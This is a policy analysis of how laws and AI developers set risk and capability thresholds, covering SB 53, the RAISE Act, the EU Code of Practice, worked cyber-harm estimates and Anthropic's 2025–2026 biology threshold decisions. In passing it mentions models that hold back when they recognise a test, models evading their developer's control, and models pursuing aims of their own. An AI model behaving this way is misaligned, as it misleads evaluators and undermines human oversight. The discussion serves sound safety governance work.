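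Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow a reactor's chain reaction. The operating reactivity margin was roughly the absorbing power remaining in the core, counted in standard rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15. The authorities had added these limits after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. Staff at Chernobyl understood that the rods were there to help them keep power even across a very large core.

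The margin also affected the reactor's stability. In this design, more steam in the cooling water could speed up the reaction, and the effect grew stronger as operators withdrew rods. A small rise in power could then produce more steam, which raised the power further. Rods that were fully out were also useless for a quick shutdown. Because of a design fault, inserting them could briefly increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this effect at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told all plants of this type that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did.

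Operators could not readily see the margin either. The IAEA group found that the equipment for determining it stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 inputs. According to Nuclear Engineering International, later calculations put the margin at eight rods shortly before the explosion. The operators probably did not know this figure, though they may have known that the margin was falling.

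A defender of rules could reply that the operators should have obeyed the 15-rod limit. They had already broken it for several hours the day before. The group still considered their conduct very poor. When they could not reach the planned test power of 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200. The group's 1986 report had stated that the plant banned continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but the group later found that no such ban existed and thought there should have been one.

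When people urgently want to finish a test, they can easily abandon a limit that they neither see nor understand. If an AI company caps the number of actions a model may take without human approval, and its engineers think the cap is meant to save money, they will probably raise it when computing gets cheaper.

A dial showing the margin would not have been enough on its own, because the same count of 15 rods could describe many arrangements, including some that left the rods badly placed for an emergency. The IAEA group questioned whether the margin was an adequate measure at all. The changes reported at plants of this type after the accident included a numerical display of the margin in the control room, fixed absorbers to make the reactors more stable, and a requirement for two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The group also blamed a regulator that was too weak to resist pressure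 for production and left many safety requirements unenforced.

### Who draws the boundary in AI law

As of December 2026, the main AI safety laws in the United States and Europe require some actions, such as publishing documents and reporting incidents, but they mostly leave each developer to state its own boundary of unacceptable risk.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* is the clearest example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Developers must publish governance frameworks and transparency reports. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so the state may know more than the public about how close a company is to its boundary.

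California's attorney general can sue developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and failing to comply with one's own framework counts as a violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company in the top tier, one penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An amendment reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to another California Legislature analysis.

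New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator with power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This office may be able to add detail as the technology changes without waiting for a new statute.

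The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it defines its own levels of risk and explains which it will accept. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

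The US federal government relies on formally voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Yet in June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). As a result, the government can enforce a boundary that is barely visible to outsiders, who cannot tell what would lead it to block a model.

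In September 2026 the White House also signed an accord with developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These could become the first common American standards for how AI companies manage themselves, but the commitments are voluntary.

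| Instrument | Conduct it prescribes | Who states the boundary | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, report incidents | The developer | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The developer | New York's attorney general and financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess systemic risks and document the results | The developer, within the AI Act's general duty | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
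| US pre-release access | Give the government early access | The government, without published criteria | No licensing duty, but the government has used export controls |
| White House accord | Form safety teams, hire auditors | No common boundary yet | Nobody, as a matter of law |

### Rules and principles for AI developers

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company risks a penalty if it commits to stop work at a precise test score and then carries on, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and often relied on private tests that outsiders could not check. If one company adopts weaker conditions, the others come under pressure to match it.

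The best case for common rules is probably that a legal minimum protects a cautious company from a less cautious rival, and gives its safety staff something firmer than their own judgement to cite when arguing about a launch date. Anterola and colleagues propose such a minimum and a shared way of measuring it, and would leave companies free to be stricter. Rules also clarify what companies must do, though New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

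The case for principles is that few precise rules can be written well. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical limit. A legislature that set one anyway would make a guess look like a measured limit. Developers might also train their models to do well on whichever test the law named, and the test could stop being a good measure of risk while the law stayed in force. A general duty to keep risk low would still apply to a danger that nobody had listed.

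In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, Denyer and Pilbeam asked safety experts how organisations try to prevent repeated failures and identified 18 categories of practice. They concluded that rules and principles are both necessary, in a balance that depends on context. Concentrating on rules makes changes easier to carry out but may limit their breadth and effectiveness.

It seems reasonable to prescribe conduct for AI developers where the right action depends little on what the newest model can do. For example, rules can require companies to report serious incidents, protect staff who raise concerns, admit independent auditors and test their safeguards on a schedule, and an inspector can check whether they have. The boundary needs more flexibility, but a developer should not be free to move it alone. A regulator could require written reasons for every change to a threshold and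 have someone outside the company review those reasons before the next release. New York's new office could also adapt Hale and Borys's proposal by asking developers each year which rules their staff had worked around and why, then changing the rules that no longer fit.

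## Defining unacceptable risk in words and in numbers

A regulator can review changes to a developer's limits only if those limits make clear how much risk is too much. The most direct way to do this is to set a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept. An example is "no more than a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people". The threshold needs both a likelihood and a severity, because a company that promises only to avoid accidents on that scale might still be willing to run a one in ten chance of causing one.

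Many industries use two thresholds, which divide risk into three ranges. Above the upper threshold, risk is intolerable and the activity may not go ahead. Below the lower one, risk is acceptable and nobody has to reduce it further. Between them, risk is tolerable only if the operator makes it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this arrangement to a British law of 1974. Operators typically meet the ALARP condition once the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

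### Limits for nuclear plants

British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant that exposes its nearest neighbours to a risk of one in 50,000 may run, but if a new filter would halve that risk at modest cost, the operator has to install it.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the British safety regulator drew on the risks people accept in common activities such as driving when it set these limits. In 1990, road accidents killed about 5,200 people in Great Britain, or roughly one in 11,000. The upper limit for a nuclear plant is therefore close to the average person's risk of dying on the roads that year.

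In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a fraction of existing risk. An accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of accidental death. The NRC put that existing risk at about five in 10,000 a year, so the limit is about five in ten million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

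Both derivations rely on statistics about how people already die. Regulators elsewhere have often copied a limit from another industry or country, and many have settled on one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a likelihood of one in a million a year. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

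The meaning of a risk limit also depends on which harms it covers. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times each of the old ones. An AI threshold would also have to specify which harms it covers and over what period. A 12-month period would suit a company's planning, but someone might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help.

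The size of the exposed population matters even more. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by it each year, the expected toll is one death per century. If an AI model exposed all eight billion people to the same risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A risk limit that is reasonable for one plant's neighbours may therefore be far too high for a product that can affect anyone.

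### How AI policies define severe harm

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The commitments let companies define these thresholds by estimates of risk, model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company can keep its promise without estimating a probability.

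California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more concretely, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

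The text of New York's amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figures. Both states first considered a higher number of victims. The original RAISE Act covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 used a figure of more than 100, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Neither final definition includes a probability, so companies could disagree about whether a one in 1,000 chance of such an incident is "material".

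Developers' own definitions vary more widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collected the definitions that 12 companies had published by late 2025. Some companies gave numbers of deaths or dollars, while Meta described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams.

| Policy | Severity of harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
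| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No figure |
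| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | "Heightened risk" |

These differences could affect decisions. A cyberattack that killed nobody but destroyed $20 billion of property would be a catastrophe under Californian law if a model carried it out without human oversight, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

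None of the 12 companies stated a maximum acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability, or documented a process for choosing one. Stelling and colleagues also found almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues aims of its own, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company may have an unpublished internal limit. Stelling and most of the team worked at SaferAI, which also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

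A precise number in a framework is not necessarily a risk threshold. In a comparison from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that xAI's framework required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit measures how often a safeguard fails, but not how likely those failures are to lead to a death. The institute also found that xAI had not tied the figure to any particular threat.

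According to the institute's summary, the limits that companies set under the EU's Code of Practice must be clear and measurable, with safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail.

### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

Risk thresholds are hard to apply directly, because someone has to estimate the risk of every new model before the company can decide what to do with it. Koessler and colleagues proposed using them to help choose capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated model ability at which risk becomes unacceptable unless the developer has added safeguards. Evaluators can test for an ability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

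Under this proposal, a company or regulator first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Specialists then build a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's abilities to actual harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes everyday decisions by testing whether a model has reached it.

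Suppose a government will accept an increase of one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and specialists estimate that ten groups a year attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success. A model could then make each attempt up to 11 times as likely to succeed without exceeding the government's limit. If 100 groups made the attempt, the model could only double each group's chance. The correct capability threshold therefore depends heavily on how many groups attempt an attack, which no AI company can observe.

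For this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They still saw advantages in having them. A company that fixes its limit in advance cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same unit of harm also shows whether a company is spending its safety budget sensibly. If its capability threshold for cyberattacks corresponds to a far higher expected death toll than its threshold for biological weapons, it is probably neglecting cyberattacks.

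Progress since 2024 has come mainly from researchers. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that developers' cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. Companies treated any model above a threshold as risky and any model below it as safe.

The Berkeley team proposed estimating risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each link shows how one quantity affects the probability of another. In a network for phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money), one point might be how convincing an AI-written message is and another the chance that its target responds. If a new experiment shows that people respond more often than expected, analysts can update that probability and recalculate the overall risk. The team worked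 through phishing as an example but did not propose a final threshold.

### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues took the idea further in July 2026 by calculating the harm that a particular model might add through cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they used the formula

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They began with a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without help from AI, and divided this among ten types of attack. For example, they attributed $100 billion to ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, based on 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and a cost of $4 million per successful attack.

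They then estimated what would happen if anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, through a public service. They assumed that attempts of this type would rise by 10%, or 5,000 a year. For the probability of success they used 60%, because the model had completed six out of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The added harm is

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

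The same calculation for all ten types gives $67.9 billion. The team compared this with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in SB 53. Exposure here means the harm that remains under a given form of access. To keep it below $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would have to cut it to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it would be with public access, which means preventing about 98.5% of the added harm.

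Some of these inputs have much better support than others.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Published estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Division among ten types of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Authors' estimates, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Authors' estimates |
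| Success rate against large companies | 60% | Test on a simulated network |
| Success rates for other attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Authors' estimates |
| Exposure if only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of public access, depending on the attacker's skill | Authors' estimates |

The result depends on the assumed cost of cybercrime. At $100 billion a year, exposure could be about 7% of public access, but at $1 trillion, only about 0.7%. The success rate is less certain than the test makes it seem. When the team multiplied separate estimates for each stage of an attack on a company network, they got 8.4% instead of 60%, and they did not resolve the sevenfold difference. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders, although they expected defensive tools to be most effective against the common, low-skill attacks that make up most of the total.

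The permitted exposure also depends little on the ability that the test measures. Anterola and colleagues report that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing, scams and simple malware. By the same arithmetic, its exposure would have to fall to 2%. Raising the success rate from zero to 60% tightens that limit only to 1.5%. The calculation depends much more on the researchers' guesses about ordinary fraud. They also propose a trigger that is based on the simulated attack itself and does not depend on the dollar figures.

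Another difficulty, as the authors acknowledge, is that the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, while SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident. The largest component is $19.2 billion from about 1.9 million account takeovers costing $10,000 each, and no single takeover comes near the legal definition of a catastrophe.

The same inputs can produce a figure closer to the one in the law. The average successful attack would cost more than $1 billion in only two of the ten types: disrupting critical infrastructure, and a strategic attack on a whole country. By the paper's estimates, the model would add 1.2 attempts a year of the first type, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year of the second, each with a 0.1% chance. Together these amount to roughly a 1 in 380 chance per year of an incident on that scale. This figure rests entirely on the paper's assumptions about the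 most sophisticated attackers, and SB 53 gives no probability to compare it with.

### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, and divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the biological agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the probabilities multiply. If each stage had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 1.6% of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double that to 3.1%, because the physical stages would be as hard as before.

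But multiplying six figures can also make an attack seem harder than it is, because an attacker may have several ways to acquire an agent. If two independent ways each work 10% of the time, at least one works 19% of the time. The team also saw signs that automated laboratories and biological design software are starting to lower the physical barriers, so any estimate could soon be out of date.

The main obstacle is missing data. Security researchers can count cyberattacks, record losses and correct their estimates when new figures arrive. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. There is also no biology test that covers every stage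 of an attack, can still measure improvement in models and is trusted by several developers. Anterola and colleagues therefore specified what a future limit should measure but left its value open.

### Precise numbers and flexible words

Numbers make it easier to locate disagreements and let people test claims in ways that a promise to avoid "significant" harm does not. A critic of the cyber calculation can replace the 10% rise in attempts with 2% and see how the answer changes. Auditors can ask a company to show that its checks on customers prevent 98.5% of the added harm.

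Words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" also allow a company to adjust a limit when a model reaches it. Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 involving Anthropic's threshold for models that could "significantly help" skilled groups create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that, on a literal reading, many models already gave such groups significant help. It argued that this reading did not match the risk that worried it, concluded that the model was below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the published threshold, or easily distinguished it from a decision to move the limit.

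If a numerical limit lets a company release a model only when the estimated risk is below one in 10,000, the company has a strong reason to arrive at one in 20,000, and these estimates are uncertain enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among assessors, so that each estimates one step of an attack without knowing how the total would affect the release decision. Regulators could also make their own estimates. The risk would still be poorly known under either measure, and executives who see an exact figure may think they understand the danger better than they do.

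For cyberattacks, the case for numbers seems stronger, because incident data can gradually replace the guesses. Even there, a developer should publish a range with its assumptions instead of a single percentage. For biological weapons, describing the unacceptable outcome is more honest than calculating a limit. Developers could still state what probability of that outcome they would accept. "We will not accept more than a one in 100,000 chance per year" is a value judgement, and a company can make it before anyone knows how to measure the risk accurately. A stated limit would at least give outside experts something to argue with when they think the real risk is higher.

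### Added risk and total risk

A threshold has to specify whether it limits the total risk or only the risk that a model adds, called marginal risk, because dangers such as cybercrime existed long before language models. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, since a developer cannot be responsible for all cybercrime. They would still measure the increase in absolute terms, such as additional deaths, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

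The result depends on whether a developer compares its model with a world without AI, its own previous model or the best model a rival already offers. Comparing with rivals makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equivalent one. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one look harmless. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. This gradual change resembles the migration that Rasmussen described.

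Suppose every developer sets the same limit, that a new model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. After 50 releases that each add that much, the added risk is about one in 200 per year, although no company has exceeded its limit. A cap on the total would prevent this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

Fixing the baseline in the past is simpler. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives novices seeking biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, so later models cannot raise the baseline. SB 53 also limits comparisons with other models. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes frontier models. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the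 same answer.

### Who is entitled to set the limit

People disagree widely about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development leads to human extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He called this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, put the current risk well into double-digit percentages, far above what he would accept. He also pointed out that such a limit cannot apply separately to each model. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

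When a company sets a limit for this kind of risk, it decides for people who have not agreed and may not share in the profits. Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but Häggström doubts this rule can work for a whole society. Almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, and majority rule would make some people bear a risk they had refused. He argues that developers instead need democratic consent from voters who understand the danger, and that voters have not given it.

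Koessler and colleagues similarly consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, though they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds now. The NRC set a precedent when it consulted the public on its nuclear safety goals. A government would still depend on developers to know what their models can do, but it has intelligence about attackers that developers lack.

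A regulator in California or New York could consult the public and then publish a maximum acceptable probability for the harm that state law already defines. It could also require developers to explain how their capability thresholds keep the risk below that maximum.

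## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs added safeguards. It can limit risk only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. One example is the ability to help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. No responsible evaluator would test this by helping a beginner make one, so developers run safer tests and infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

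### From a test score to harm

Evaluators use a model's score to infer what it can do, then how much uplift that ability would give a particular kind of person, and then how much harm would follow. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about growing viruses. The developer has to judge whether the model would do as well when a confused beginner describes a failed experiment, whether the beginner could carry out its advice, and how many such people would attempt an attack.

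A score can understate ability if evaluators don't draw out everything the model can do. In an October 2024 entry in the change log for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also hold back if it recognises a test. A score can overstate ability if the model saw the answers during training.

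Anthropic's first policy allowed for such errors with a sixfold buffer, in training scale, between the models it tested and a dangerous level of ability. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

Even an accurate measure of a model's ability may be a poor measure of uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests practical laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models scored about 52% on it by April 2026, compared with about 22% for human experts. But a beginner with expert advice can still contaminate every sample. In a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, attack plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more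 viable than those from teams with only the internet.

The step from uplift to harm depends on the number of attackers and the obstacles they meet, which the expected-harm calculations had to guess.

### How three companies word their thresholds

A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies in 2025. The table below paraphrases Anthropic's thresholds from July 2026 and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Anterola and colleagues treated as current that month.

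| Hazard | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm |
| Biology, higher level | Replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without people | None |
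| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks, higher level | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |
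| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

These thresholds apply at different steps in the inference from test score to harm. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, which is fairly close to what a test measures. Anthropic's lower biology threshold describes how much a model helps a person, and Google DeepMind's biology and cyber thresholds describe added harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower cyber threshold by automating an intrusion, while Google DeepMind would still have to decide whether the resulting harm was severe.

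Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible concern in earlier versions of its policy but set no threshold for them, and it dropped the category in February 2026. Its current policy does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. The company considers it impossible to do so at the present stage of AI development.

### The activation of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous biological content and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to help a beginner build a weapon, although it had not established that the model could.

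Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In October 2024, the company had stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and begun requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough away. If the evidence was unclear, the argument failed and the stricter safeguards applied.

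According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evaluation report that accompanied Opus 4, the tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, probing by experts, virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. From the combined results, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift.

OpenAI made a similar decision later that year. It did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its lower biology threshold, but treated the model as though it had.

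### The grey zone

The grey zone is the range in which a developer can no longer show that risk is low but cannot show that it is high. When Anthropic announced a new version of its policy in February 2026, it said it was in this position, which it called a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results weren't enough to show that they were dangerous.

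The zone exists because showing that risk is low takes different evidence from showing that it is high. A developer can show that risk is low by finding one essential task at which the model fails. For example, a model that cannot explain how to keep cells alive in a dish cannot guide a beginner through growing a virus in them. If the model can do that task, many other obstacles may remain, and showing that risk is high requires evidence that people with the model's help can get past all of them.

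Laboratory trials can provide some of this evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about uplift than any written test because it measures what people can do in the laboratory.

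But a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose half the participants had a model's help, and 10% of the others completed the tasks. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raised the success rate to at least about 27%. It would probably miss a doubling to 20%.

Anthropic used a doubling of scores as a warning level in its trials, which compared laboratory protocols written with and without a model. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be noise.

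Trials also take a long time. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

This delay matters more when results are reassuring than when they are alarming. If a trial finds that an old model greatly helps beginners, the developer can assume that a more capable successor would too. If it finds little help, the developer learns much less about the successor. Slow trials may therefore eventually show that risk is high, but they can rarely show that the newest model is safe.

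A developer that cannot resolve the question also finds it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and other companies, but found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for common safeguards.

### The 2026 judgements on biology

Anthropic has continued to treat its leading models as having reached the lower biology threshold, including Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). But in April 2026, almost a year after the activation, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold. By then the more urgent question was whether its models had reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

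Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold in May 2026, after it had difficulty applying the phrase "significantly help" to Opus 4.7. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

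The revised threshold covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, while the old one covered only those that could do far more. But a model now has to replace a rare specialist to reach the threshold, whereas significant help was previously enough. Soon after the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached the new threshold. That finding might have been enough to meet the old one.

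Anthropic called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this verdict rested mostly on exercises with people, in which the model had failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than one from May.

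In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Each scenario had 16 participants, and 14 in the first and 13 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

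Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have changed it. The question is reasonable because the estimated time saved almost doubled from one model to the next, and an outsider cannot tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 6 would be enough. Anthropic could publish such conditions before its next exercise, even if it later had to explain why it departed from them.

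When Anthropic was unsure in 2025 whether a model had crossed the lower threshold, it acted as if the model had, but it did not do the same when it was unsure about the higher threshold in 2026. The same evidence can support either decision unless a developer decides in advance whether it must prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

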